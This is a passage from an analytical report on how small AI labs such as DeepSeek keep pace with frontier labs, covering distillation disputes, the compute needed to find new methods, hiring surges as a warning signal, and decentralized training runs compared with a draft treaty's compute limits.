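What worked was simpler. For R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, DeepSeek's software checked only whether the final answer was right and in the required format. It ignored the quality of the reasoning. The training algorithm, called group relative policy optimization, was DeepSeek's own, and its researchers had published it earlier in 2024, before o1 came out. The model writes 16 answers to each question, and the software compares each answer's reward with the rest of the group:

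advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct and a correct answer earns one point, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The usual algorithm needs a second model, often about as large as the first, to predict the rewards. DeepSeek's method saves memory and computation by doing without it.

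Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's score on AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, slightly above o1's. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, four months after OpenAI announced o1. DeepSeek took the goal and general approach from OpenAI, but it had to find the reward rule, discover that a strong base model needs no human-written examples of reasoning, and build software that kept training stable. Outsiders still don't know whether OpenAI used the same method.

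DeepSeek might have developed a reasoning model without o1, since it already had the algorithm. The R1-Zero run cost only about $200,000 in computing, so OpenAI's proof that the approach worked probably saved DeepSeek less money than in the example above. But that proof gave DeepSeek a strong reason to put its best people on the problem.

### The disputes over distillation

R1 also started a dispute about whether DeepSeek had learned from OpenAI's outputs as well as following its example. In January 2025, media reports suggested that OpenAI researchers believed it had. DeepSeek told the referees of its Nature paper that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American. It acknowledged that the training data for V3, the model underlying R1, included AI-generated text from the web. *DeepSeek-R1* adds that some of those web pages contained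 many answers from OpenAI models, but that DeepSeek did not include them intentionally.

The denial is fairly believable. OpenAI had hidden o1's raw reasoning, so DeepSeek could not easily have copied it. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who reviewed the paper, could not be completely sure, but said other labs' attempts to repeat the recipe suggest that it works well enough without OpenAI's examples. Nobody outside DeepSeek can check this, because the company has not published its training data. In *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, a critic of the Nature paper argues that documenting data should be mandatory.

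The accusations became more specific in 2026. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Anthropic says that distillation is generally legitimate and that leading labs use it to make smaller versions of their own models. It objects to the fake accounts and to the use of Claude to train competing models. Fortune observed that the line between such copying and standard industry practice is unclear.

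In September, several U.S. agencies issued a joint advisory about "industrial-scale" distillation by Chinese companies. China's commerce ministry called the charges groundless and said distillation is a neutral technique that American companies use too (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026). In November, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, and found that Chinese organizations were using American models' outputs in increasingly sophisticated ways (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026).

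These findings make it very likely that Chinese developers distill American models, but they don't show how much the labs gain from it. News Made Clear's *Chinese developers use US AI models to train domestic systems, Reuters reports* (2026) describes the extent of the practice and its effect on the technology race as uncertain. One way to judge the scale is to compare Anthropic's figures for each lab, in *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale*, with the roughly 805,000 examples DeepSeek used in one stage of R1's post-training.

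| Lab | Alleged exchanges with Claude | Compared with R1's examples |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 0.2 times as many |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | 4 times as many |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 16 times as many |

Many of the exchanges may have been useless for training, but there were enough of them to matter in post-training. When DeepSeek trained several smaller models on R1's outputs, they reasoned better than the original versions. The effect in pre-training would be tiny. At 5,000 tokens each, 16 million exchanges come to 80 billion tokens, or about 0.2 percent of the text DeepSeek used for V4-Pro.

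The amount of copying also doesn't seem to determine how well a lab does. By Anthropic's count, MiniMax had almost four times as many exchanges as Moonshot, yet Moonshot is the small lab closest to the frontier. Distillation probably helps a capable lab catch up faster in particular skills, such as coding with tools, but it can't replace the chips and engineers needed to pre-train a model.

### Methods that small labs invented

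Small labs have also made their own discoveries. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogs 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek developed five of the 17 in V3, including its compressed attention memory and its method for balancing load among the model's experts. Barnett warns that this share is probably too high, because companies tend to cite their own work. Most of the other 12 came from companies and universities in the United States and Europe.

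DeepSeek's discoveries then spread. Huan Sun, a researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that R1 might have inspired almost all of the reinforcement-learning work on language models in 2025. Subbarao Kambhampati, who reviewed the Nature paper, said DeepSeek "basically showed its hand", so that others could check and improve its algorithms, according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent U.S. developers now build products directly on Chinese models.

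It is harder to tell whether OpenAI, Google or Anthropic have adopted DeepSeek's methods, because they rarely say how they train their models. They may also have found some of the same methods earlier and kept them secret. Most of DeepSeek's inventions lowered the cost of reaching a level of capability that other labs had already reached. Small labs therefore depended in part on the leaders' discoveries, but they did more than copy them.

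### How much computing a new idea takes

Barnett tested whether small labs mostly follow because new ideas take enormous computing power to find, which would mean a lab with few chips could never set the frontier. For each of 36 innovations, Barnett estimated the computing power used in the original paper's experiments. About half could have been done on eight H100s or fewer. Eight H100s cost about $250,000 at 2025 prices, and Scher considers a cluster of that size effectively undetectable. A similar share of the innovations used less total compute than training GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model.

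The original experiments behind the Transformer, the design that nearly all language models now use, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight older chips. Eight H100s at 40 percent of their peak speed could repeat them in about four hours.

Recent innovations have taken much more compute. Of the eight from 2024 in the catalog, seven took more than 6 × 10²² FLOP each. The same eight H100s would need at least eight months for any one of those seven, and almost four years for the largest. DeepSeek's five innovations took about 5.4 × 10²³ FLOP in total, a sixth of the compute for V3. Barnett finds that the compute used to develop innovations has grown by a factor of about 2.5 per year. If this continues, the typical innovation that needs any significant amount of compute will take 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028.

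Even these figures understate what labs spent. They leave out failed experiments, the earlier work each idea built on, and later tests of whether it still worked in larger models. They are also a poor guide to how many chips a researcher needs at once. Some methods for splitting a model across chips took very little total compute, but the experiments for one of them used hardware equivalent to nearly 500 H100s.

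In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed innovations from small models to measure how much each had improved training efficiency. Together, the innovations they tested made training less than 10 times more efficient. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

Their proposed explanation is that a few innovations become more valuable as models grow. They trained Transformers and LSTMs, an older design, at several sizes. The LSTMs needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformers to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. If this trend continued up to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical level of compute in 2023, the gap would be a factor of 352.

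Another large gain came from correcting how developers divide compute between model size and the amount of training text. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total improvement of 3,360 times, or nearly 12 doublings. These two changes account for more than 10 of those doublings.

The size of these gains is uncertain, because the largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, less than a ten-thousandth as many as the largest K2-Horizon model. Gundlach and colleagues also did not test different training data or mixture-of-experts designs, and they stopped at innovations from 2023, before reasoning models. The general pattern still seems plausible, because it fits what people in the industry say, which is that small experiments are a poor guide to large runs.

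The two studies are compatible. A small team with eight chips could have invented the Transformer, but it could not have found out how valuable the Transformer would become. That took larger experiments, and a lab that runs them has to bet on ideas that look unremarkable at small scale. A follower learns which ideas worked without paying for those experiments. This is probably the main reason small labs can keep up with discoveries they could not have afforded to make.

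### The people each task needs

*DeepSeek-R1* describes what each of its 18 core contributors did, so readers can compare the people who found the method with those who put it into practice. Two, Peiyi Wang and Daya Guo, showed that rewarding only final answers produces long chains of reasoning. Junxiao Song proposed the training algorithm and the rule-based rewards for mathematics. Six built the software that ran the training. The other nine mostly refined the algorithm, chose training tasks, designed rewards and organized the labeling of data.

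A follower with the finished recipe could perhaps have done without the first three, but would still have needed people to do the work of the other fifteen. By this rough count, a team setting the frontier needs only a few more people than a follower. Those people must be able to choose the right idea before anyone knows it will work, and they need enough computing power to try many ideas that fail.

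Scher writes that the skills needed to advance the frontier are rare. The R1 case gives this some support. Every major lab was publishing research on longer thinking time by mid-2024, but only OpenAI and then DeepSeek turned it into a leading model within the next few months. However, the people who succeeded at DeepSeek were not famous beforehand. Governments could identify people who can advance the frontier by their past discoveries, but would miss those who had not made one yet.

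Followers would be even harder to identify, because their work depends on software engineering, data preparation and patience with failed runs, and many more people have those skills. A watch list of researchers known for original ideas would therefore do more to slow progress at the frontier than to stop a state from reproducing last year's best model.

### If the leaders stopped or went silent

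Under an international halt, the leading labs would stop producing new examples for others to follow. In a milder case, they would keep selling better models but publish nothing about them, which would affect followers quite differently.

| Source of help | If leaders kept releasing models but published nothing | If leaders stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that something is possible | Would continue | Would end at the last level reached |
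| Papers, code and open weights | Existing ones would remain, and other followers might add more | Existing ones would remain |
| Experienced staff | Would still change jobs | More might look for work |
| Model outputs | Available while followers had access | Available from old models, including downloaded ones |

Keeping methods secret would slow followers only moderately. OpenAI disclosed little of o1's method, yet DeepSeek released a similar model only four months later. Cutting off access to models might slow followers more. On June 12, 2026, the U.S. Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain licenses before providing its two most advanced models to any foreigner. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones. General access to the more widely used model returned on July 1. Woodward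 and Rogoyski point out that China could also restrict its companies' future open-weight models. Neither government could recall weights that people had already downloaded.

If the leaders stopped altogether, a follower could still catch up with the best model they had shown, using methods already public and its own experiments. The best small labs could probably do this in less than a year if they kept their chips. After that, they would have to set the frontier themselves.

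*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) argues that better algorithms could keep improving models even if computing power stopped growing. It points out that V3 matched or beat Meta's Llama 3.1 405B with about a tenth of the chip-hours. Barnett also concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Gundlach and colleagues expect a larger slowdown, because researchers with less compute would find it harder to recognize the most valuable ideas and to use them.

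A halt on research would slow progress further. Scher guesses that it would cut total frontier research effort to between 1 and 10 percent of today's level. Barnett cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about 3 each year, so a tenfold reduction takes about two years. If progress were proportional to effort, the same reduction would take about 21 years at 10 percent of today's level and more than 200 years at 1 percent. The reduction would probably come sooner, because the remaining researchers would work on the most promising ideas first, and a determined state could put far more people on the problem than Scher's guess suggests.

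## Hiring surges as a visible signal

Governments that can't list everyone able to train a near-frontier model might instead watch for organizations that suddenly hire such people. This would work if newcomers had to recruit noticeably before reaching the frontier. Some American newcomers did, but DeepSeek and the other small Chinese labs reached it without outsiders recognizing their hiring as a warning.

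### What counts as a surge

A hiring surge can be described by how many specialists a company hires in a given time and where they worked before. Total headcount can be misleading because it also includes workers such as data labelers. In September 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI laid off 500 data labelers from its largest team. Hiring 500 data labelers is much weaker evidence of a company's ability to train a model than hiring eight researchers from Google and OpenAI.

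A workable definition of a surge is at least five people who have worked at Google, OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta joining an organization within a year. Founders count, because they have to leave other jobs too. The threshold of five is arbitrary, but it fits Luan's view that a few experienced people can lead a group of juniors.

In testing this signal, success means releasing a model no more than six months behind the frontier on a broad public measure. The lead time is the number of months from when the surge becomes public to that release.

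### xAI

xAI is the clearest case of a surge that led to a frontier model. Musk founded it in March 2023 with eleven researchers. Beltran (2023), in *xAI org chart*, lists the earlier employers of ten of them. Seven had worked at Google or its lab DeepMind, including Igor Babuschkin, who had also been at OpenAI. The other three came from OpenAI, Microsoft and Tesla. The eleventh founder, Jimmy Ba, taught at the University of Toronto. So eight of the eleven had experience at a leading lab, which makes the founding team a surge by itself.

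Word of Musk's plans began to leak in February 2023, according to ETCentric's *Musk Staffs xAI with Execs from Top Technology Companies* (2023). On July 12, xAI launched a website that introduced its team and invited applications, and McBride (2023) reported the founders' backgrounds the same day.

| Date | Event | Months since founding |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Musk founds xAI | 0 |
| July 2023 | xAI announces its team | 4 |
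| November 2023 | First model, Grok 1 | 8 |
| May 2024 | $6 billion funding round and a public call for recruits | 14 |
| September 2024 | Cluster of 100,000 H100 chips comes online | 18 |
| February 2025 | Grok 3 | 23 |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | 28 |

Grok 1 was well behind GPT-4. Grok 3 took first place on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, so it is a reasonable choice for xAI's first frontier-level model, giving a lead time of 19 months from the public announcement. If users' votes are considered unreliable, the lead time could instead be measured to Grok 4, which did very well on a wider range of tests. That would make it 24 months.

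Anyone enforcing a treaty with a low compute limit would have had much less warning. Grok 1 had 314 billion parameters and used about a quarter of them for each token. Training a model of that size passes 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, after about 2.1 trillion tokens. xAI didn't say how much text it used, but two trillion tokens was already normal in 2023, so xAI probably passed the limit within four months of announcing its team.

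The team could not have trained Grok 3 without Colossus, the cluster xAI built in Memphis. *Elon Musk is recruiting xAI staffers* (Hetzner, 2024) reported that Musk was publicly looking for more staff the day after the company announced $6 billion in funding. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 chips, 100,000 H100s would have cost about half of that.

Musk said in early September 2024 that the cluster had come online that weekend after 122 days of work, which implies a start in early May. But Fortune (2024) reports that xAI picked the Memphis site only in June, the same month the local chamber of commerce announced the project. So some work had probably been going on for a month before outsiders knew where the cluster would be. Outsiders then had about eight months until Grok 3.

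xAI also didn't have to hire everyone who worked on the cluster. NVIDIA (2024) describes itself as joint builder, and says that training began 19 days after the first rack of chips arrived. A count of xAI's own recruits therefore leaves out some of the expertise behind Colossus.

### How fast xAI hired

How quickly xAI grew is hard to determine. Beltran's chart from November 2023 names twelve technical staff, but only those she could identify. By 2025 the company had more than 1,200 employees, many of them data labelers. Later figures may cover different businesses. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) confirms that xAI absorbed the social network X in March 2025 and that SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought the combined business in February 2026.

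Commercial workforce data don't solve the problem. Revelio Labs' *How many employees work at x ai?* (2026) lists 2,257 xAI employees in 2023, 117 more than in 2022. xAI did not exist in 2022, so the data must include people from another company, perhaps X. New job postings rose from one a month in 2023 to 115 a month in 2026, an increase large enough to be believable despite such errors. But those two figures don't show how much of the increase came before Grok 3.

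Counts of hires from particular labs are more useful. In August 2025, The Information's *Elon Musk’s xAI Runs on Ex-Google Talent* used public posts and profiles to identify at least 40 former Google employees whom xAI had hired since 2023. At least 19 were researchers and engineers who joined in 2025, or about 2.5 a month, compared with about one a month before. *xAI Expands Engineering Team as AI Talent War Intensifies* (Sharma, 2025) says xAI also hired at least 14 engineers from Meta since January 2025, but doesn't identify the reports behind this number.

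The fastest hiring that outsiders have measured at xAI probably came mostly after Grok 3. Success makes a company more attractive to recruits and gives it more money for salaries. An observer who waited for a high monthly hiring rate might have noticed xAI only after it had reached the frontier. The eight veterans on the founding team were a much earlier but far smaller signal.

The veterans didn't stay. Kyle Kosic returned to OpenAI in May 2024, Babuschkin left in the summer of 2025, and by the end of March 2026 all eleven of Musk's co-founders had gone. According to anonymous accounts in *Not ‘Used to Losing’* (Pearl, 2026), Musk said xAI had "fallen behind" at an August 2026 meeting with employees of Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools that SpaceX had just bought for $60 billion. Buying a company is another way to gain many engineers at once, and it doesn't show up in job advertisements.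 In November, the AI group laid off about 60 people who had worked on image and video generation, according to The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*.

Because of these departures, a hiring surge is a poor guide to whether a lab will stay at the frontier, though it is no weaker as a warning that the lab will get there.

### Meta's superintelligence lab

Meta's hiring for its superintelligence lab in 2025 was probably the most visible surge. Meta made very large offers to OpenAI's staff and, in June, hired Alexandr Wang, the head of the data supplier Scale AI, as its chief AI officer.

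But Meta's hiring surge doesn't show whether a newcomer has to recruit first, because Meta was already an established lab, with 559 people credited on Llama 3 and huge clusters of its own. If a later Meta model does well, outsiders can't easily separate what the recruits added from what Meta's existing staff and chips would have achieved anyway. The surge was useful mainly as evidence that Meta was unhappy with its position, not that a new lab was appearing.

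### Start-ups with famous founders

Anthropic is the other clear success. Fletcher and Khan name eight people who left OpenAI to start it between December 2020 and February 2021, including Jared Kaplan, who had worked out how models improve with size, and Tom Brown, lead author on the GPT-3 paper. Anthropic released its first Claude model in March 2023, on the same day OpenAI released GPT-4. Claude was weaker than GPT-4 but competitive with everything older, so its lag was close to zero. The lead time was about 25 months.

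Thinking Machines Lab looked at least as promising. Fletcher and Khan list seven OpenAI veterans in its founding group, several of whom had led the post-training of GPT-4o. In October 2025 the company released Tinker, a service that lets customers adapt open-weight models made by others. The company has now had longer than xAI needed to come within six months of the frontier, but it isn't among the organizations known to have done so. By January 2026, four of the seven had left, three for OpenAI and one for Meta. Anyone alarmed by the company's founding should have been less concerned by then.

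Safe Superintelligence is harder to judge. Ilya Sutskever founded it in June 2024 with Daniel Gross, formerly of Apple, and Daniel Levy, another OpenAI researcher. A year later it had about 50 employees. Its stated aim is to build a safe superintelligence before it sells anything, so although it apparently hasn't released a model, that doesn't show whether its research is going well. A government project would pose the same problem, because observers who saw it hiring but never saw a product couldn't find out whether their alarm was justified.

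Former Google DeepMind researchers founded Reflection AI in 2024. It released a coding agent in 2025 and has rented computing from Musk's company, but it isn't known to have come within six months of the frontier. No good public count exists of how many veterans it hired in its first year, so its hiring may not meet the definition of a surge.

### DeepSeek, which recruited openly afterwards

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and surprised most observers. At most one of the 201 authors with known affiliations had worked at a leading American lab. According to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Unicorn DeepSeek Is on the Hunt for 150 Engineers* (2026), the founder, Liang Wenfeng, said at the time that the team had 160 people.

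Outsiders did notice a hiring drive about 17 months later. On June 25, 2026, shortly after its first outside funding round, DeepSeek announced that it would at least double the staff in every department. It promised recruits core and critical work from the start, according to AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek plans to at least double staff in all departments* (2026). TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly ramps up hiring as it maps out new growth plans* (2026) reports 33 advertised positions. With at least 308 people on staff, doubling would take about nine hires per advertised position.

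In September, Cui Tianyi, the head of the team that turns DeepSeek's models into agents, advertised about 150 engineering openings on X. The jobs involved building backend systems and the computing services that agents run on. They were for people with two to ten years of experience, whereas Liang had earlier preferred new graduates. Cui attributed the need to growth in both training workloads and users. DeepSeek had 129 million monthly users by June. The hiring therefore seems to have more to do with serving a popular product than with reaching a new level of capability.

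DeepSeek had already grown a lot without any such announcement. Its V3 list has about 187 people who were still at the company in December 2024, and its V4 list has 308 in April 2026, an increase of about 65 percent, or more if the V4 list left out data annotators. Nobody abroad seems to have treated this as a surge, presumably because the new people were not famous and had not left famous employers.

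Liang's May 2023 interview about his hiring plans and his hedge fund's chips was an early warning of another kind. It came out 20 months before R1, so the public had about as much notice of DeepSeek as of xAI. But almost everyone in the field recognized the names on xAI's website, while few people outside China had any reason to pay attention to a hedge fund recruiting graduates.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

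The table leaves out Meta, because it was already an established developer.

| Organization | Surge | Model within six months of the frontier | Lead time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Eight people from OpenAI, 2020–21 | Claude, March 2023 | 25 months | Hit |
| xAI | Eight people from Google and OpenAI, 2023 | Grok 3, February 2025 | 19 months | Hit |
| Thinking Machines | Seven people from OpenAI, 2024–25 | None known | None after 26 months | False alarm so far |
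| Safe Superintelligence | Unclear, two founders from OpenAI | None known | Not applicable | Can't be scored |
| Reflection AI | Unclear | None known | Not applicable | Can't be scored |
| DeepSeek | None before the model | R1, January 2025 | Open recruitment came 17 months later | Miss |
| Moonshot | None known | Kimi K2.5, January 2026, or earlier | No warning | Miss |
| Zhipu | None known | GLM-5.2, 2026, or earlier | No warning | Miss |

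Two of the five newcomers that came close to the frontier had a hiring surge first, and two of the three clear surges led to a frontier model. The second share is probably too high, because Adept, Inflection and Character.AI also had founders from leading labs, and none of them kept competing at the frontier on its own. If all three had surges, the share would fall to two in six. With so few cases, one more company in either direction would change both shares a lot.

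A 40 percent hit rate makes the absence of a surge weak evidence. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10 percent chance that some organization is on its way to a frontier model, then looks for a surge and finds none. Even if no other kind of organization ever has a surge, the chance falls only to about 6 percent:

0.10 × 0.60 / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90) ≈ 0.06

Both hits are American and all three misses are Chinese, perhaps partly because the definition counts only people from four American companies. If Microsoft counted as a leading lab and interns counted as veterans, DeepSeek's former Microsoft researchers and interns might have met the threshold, depending on when they joined.

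A definition that catches DeepSeek is easy to find now that everyone knows what the company achieved. In 2023, a rule that counted former Microsoft interns would presumably have flagged many Chinese technology companies, and inspectors would have had to look into all of them. Lowering the threshold from five veterans to three has the same drawback, because it would flag many start-ups that never tried to train a large model along with Mistral.

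The list of leading labs also needs regular updating. Fuli Luo, for example, took experience from DeepSeek to Xiaomi, a move that a list of only American companies would miss. Including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba would probably make the signal more useful in China from now on, though it couldn't have helped identify the first Chinese labs to get close to the frontier.

### Why the signal is weaker for a state

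Companies recruit in public because they benefit from it. xAI's launch website also advertised jobs, and Musk needed well-known researchers to persuade investors as well as to train models. DeepSeek's manager posted his openings on X to attract applicants. A secret government project would have no investors to persuade, and it could approach people privately.

A state might not need to recruit. It could reassign engineers from its universities, military laboratories and state-owned companies, or require a private lab to lend some of its staff. These people might keep their employers and job titles, in which case the move would not show up in public profiles, which reporters used to count xAI's recruits. A project that took 15 people from each of ten institutions would have as many researchers and engineers as DeepSeek had for V3, without a hiring surge at any of them.

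Private companies already staff and equip new projects from their owners' other organizations on a small scale. High-Flyer lent DeepSeek some of its employees at the beginning, and Musk brought people from Tesla to xAI. In December 2023, he also had Nvidia redirect 12,000 H100s meant for Tesla to X, which the press discovered about six months later. A government can do the same, and it usually has far more organizations to draw on than Musk does.

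Recruitment data would be more informative about a state with few experienced engineers. Such a state would have to recruit them from abroad, where their employers, colleagues and recruiters might notice them leave. The United States and China already have many experienced teams, so the absence of a hiring surge there would be almost no evidence against a secret project.

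## Training over the internet by small groups

Nearly all the labs described so far trained their models on large clusters of chips. A few groups instead pool other people's computers over the ordinary internet. Their teams are about as small as Marin's, which has ten full-time staff, but they have no large cluster, so their results help to separate the effect of know-how from the effect of access to chips.

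### Why ordinary training fails over home connections

The simplest way to split a training run is to give every computer a full copy of the model and different text to work on. After each batch, the computers average the adjustments they calculated, so all the copies stay identical. The links in a data center are fast enough for this to take little time.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) includes a calculation of how long it would take at 60 megabits per second, a typical home upload speed. For a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, each computer has to send and receive a 32-bit number for each of 671 billion parameters:

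2 × 671 billion × 32 bits / 60 million bits per second ≈ 8 days

Training on V3's 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of 63 million would take about 235,000 updates. At eight days each, the run would last about 5,000 years, compared with the 54 days DeepSeek needed. Faster chips wouldn't help, because the calculation counts only the time spent moving data. If each exchange had to finish within ten minutes, the largest possible model would have about 600 million parameters, less than a thousandth as many as V3.

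Borrowed computers are also unreliable. They differ in speed and memory, and their owners can switch them off at any moment. Ordinary training software waits for every machine at every step, so the run stops if one drops out. *AGORA* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) points out that the training of Llama 3.1 405B had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, even though Meta owned the cluster and could repair it. Epoch AI thinks clever engineering can deal with unreliable machines and that slow connections are the bigger obstacle.

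### Ways to exchange less data

One remedy is to exchange data less often. In DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, each participant trains its own copy of the model for many steps before they all average their changes. They can take up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality. Exchanging every 500 steps would cut the 5,000 years to about ten.

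The copies drift apart while they train separately, which makes training less efficient as more participants join. Epoch AI cites a study in which going from one participant to eight had the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If that pattern continued, a run with 10,000 participants would need about six times as much compute as an ordinary run to get the same result.

Participants can also compress what they send. Covenant AI, which organizes training runs through a blockchain network called Bittensor, uses a method called SparseLoCo. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe how it divides most of the changes into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest from each. Each of the 64 takes up 2 bits for a rounded value and 12 bits for its position in the block, so the data shrinks by a factor of:

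(4,096 × 32) / (64 × 14) ≈ 146

Participants save what they didn't send and add most of it to the next round's changes, so a small change that keeps recurring is eventually sent. Covenant also had participants take 30 steps between exchanges. Together, the two methods reduce the traffic by a factor of about 4,400, which would cut the 5,000 years to a little over one. The real reduction is smaller, because each participant has to download everyone else's changes.

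Both methods still require every participant to have enough memory for the whole model. Covenant expected each participant to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, the generation after the H100. Cruz, who works on a competing system, writes in *Orion-100B* that renting eight costs about $50 an hour and objects that almost nobody can join on those terms.

Pluralis Research, a start-up, splits the model itself across computers, so each one needs only a good gaming graphics card. Its Pluralis-8B model has seven stages, and each computer holds only one of them. For a passage of 4,096 tokens, one stage would normally pass about 671 megabits of intermediate results to the next, which takes more than three seconds at 200 megabits per second. Pluralis restricted the model's design so that about a hundredth as many numbers can describe these results exactly. Several computers hold copies of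 each stage. Every 20 steps, they average 5 percent of its parameters in the background, so they average each parameter once every 400 steps.

Slow connections hinder this method less as models grow. Doubling the width of a model's layers doubles the data passing between stages but roughly quadruples the arithmetic within each stage, so there is more time to send each unit of data.

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across many computers than pre-training. Most of the work is generating answers, which each computer can do by itself with a copy of the model that is a few steps out of date. The start-up Prime Intellect used more than 800 computers this way to train INTELLECT-2. The company started from QwQ-32B, which Alibaba had already pre-trained, so the run doesn't show whether a small group can build a model from scratch.

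### What the main runs produced

The rule of thumb for training compute gives these figures for the two most recent large runs:

Covenant-72B: 6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP

Pluralis-8B: 6 × 8.6 billion × 500 billion ≈ 2.6 × 10²² FLOP

Pluralis measured 3.1 × 10²² FLOP for its run. The difference may be partly because its computers repeat some calculations to save memory. The table compares the two with earlier runs by Prime Intellect and Nous Research, another start-up. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and random guessing scores 25 percent on it.

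| Run | Developer | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | Prime Intellect | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Up to 14 at once, with 112 H100s | 32.7% on MMLU |
| Consilience (2025) | Nous Research | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Unknown, by approval only | 24.2% on MMLU |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | Covenant AI | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | At least 70, about 17 at once | 67.1% on MMLU |
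| Pluralis-8B (July 2026) | Pluralis Research | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | 330, about 60 at once | Training loss close to an ordinary run's |

Covenant-72B is the most impressive of these. Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in its own data centers with almost twice as much compute, scored 65.6 percent on MMLU. Llama 2 did better on most of the other tests and averaged 71.3 percent across all seven, compared with 69.6 for Covenant-72B. Training over the internet therefore doesn't seem to have reduced Covenant's quality much. The comparison somewhat favors Covenant, though, because it could use better public training data released after Llama 2 came out in July 2023. *ImportAI 449* (2026) describes Covenant-72B as a model people would have been pleased with in 2023 or 2024. That puts it at least two years behind the frontier, much further behind than the small labs in China.

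Pluralis-8B trained for 40 days in May and June 2026. Avraham and colleagues compared its training loss with that of a similar model on an ordinary cluster and found that the cluster model's was only slightly lower. But the comparison model had the same restricted design and averaged its parameters in the same way, so the result shows that unreliable computers did little harm, but not how much the compression hurt training. The cluster model also ran for less than half as many steps.

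Two other runs were large but had much weaker results. Orion-100B, from the company Macrocosmos, has 100 billion parameters, but Cruz's team stopped training it after two days and 1.1 billion tokens to save money. The run used about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which is enough to show that the system works but far too little to produce a useful model. Consilience used almost five times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, yet it scored lower on all seven tests that Lidin and colleagues gave both models. Nous may not have meant that version to be final, but the result shows that a group can gather a lot of computing power and still get a poor model.

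### Compared with the frontier and the draft treaty's limits

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about 1,000 times less than frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. The upper figure implies that frontier runs used roughly 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If frontier runs have kept growing fivefold each year, the largest would now use about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than 6,000 times as much as Covenant-72B. This is an extrapolation, because the leading labs rarely disclose their compute.

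The small labs with clusters are much closer to these groups in scale. Marin's latest model, which finished pre-training in November 2026, took about five times as much compute as Covenant-72B, DeepSeek-V3 took about seven times as much, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about 20 times as much.

All four runs in the table used more than 10²² FLOP, the level at which monitoring starts in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, and less than 10²⁴ FLOP, the level at which the ban starts. Covenant-72B came closest to the ban, at just under half the limit.

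Even organizers who wanted to comply with the draft would find it hard to hold a public run like these. They would have to submit all their code and data in advance, use only approved methods, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors present at the training facility. A run on hundreds of people's computers has no single facility, and its participants change every day.

The draft also requires any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s to be in a monitored facility. Chips "networked to perform workloads together" count as one cluster even if they are in different places. The computers in the Pluralis run had a combined rated speed of 39,749 trillion operations per second, equal to about 40 H100s, and Covenant's participants had even more computing power. Both runs would have broken this hardware rule, though both were far too small to fall under the draft's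 ban on large training runs.

### Epoch AI's forecast and the 2026 runs

Epoch AI found that the compute used in the largest internet training runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold per year. Frontier training compute had recently grown 5-fold per year. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink 4-fold each year, and a 1,000-fold gap would close in about five years. Epoch AI estimates five and a half years, which is after the end of the decade.

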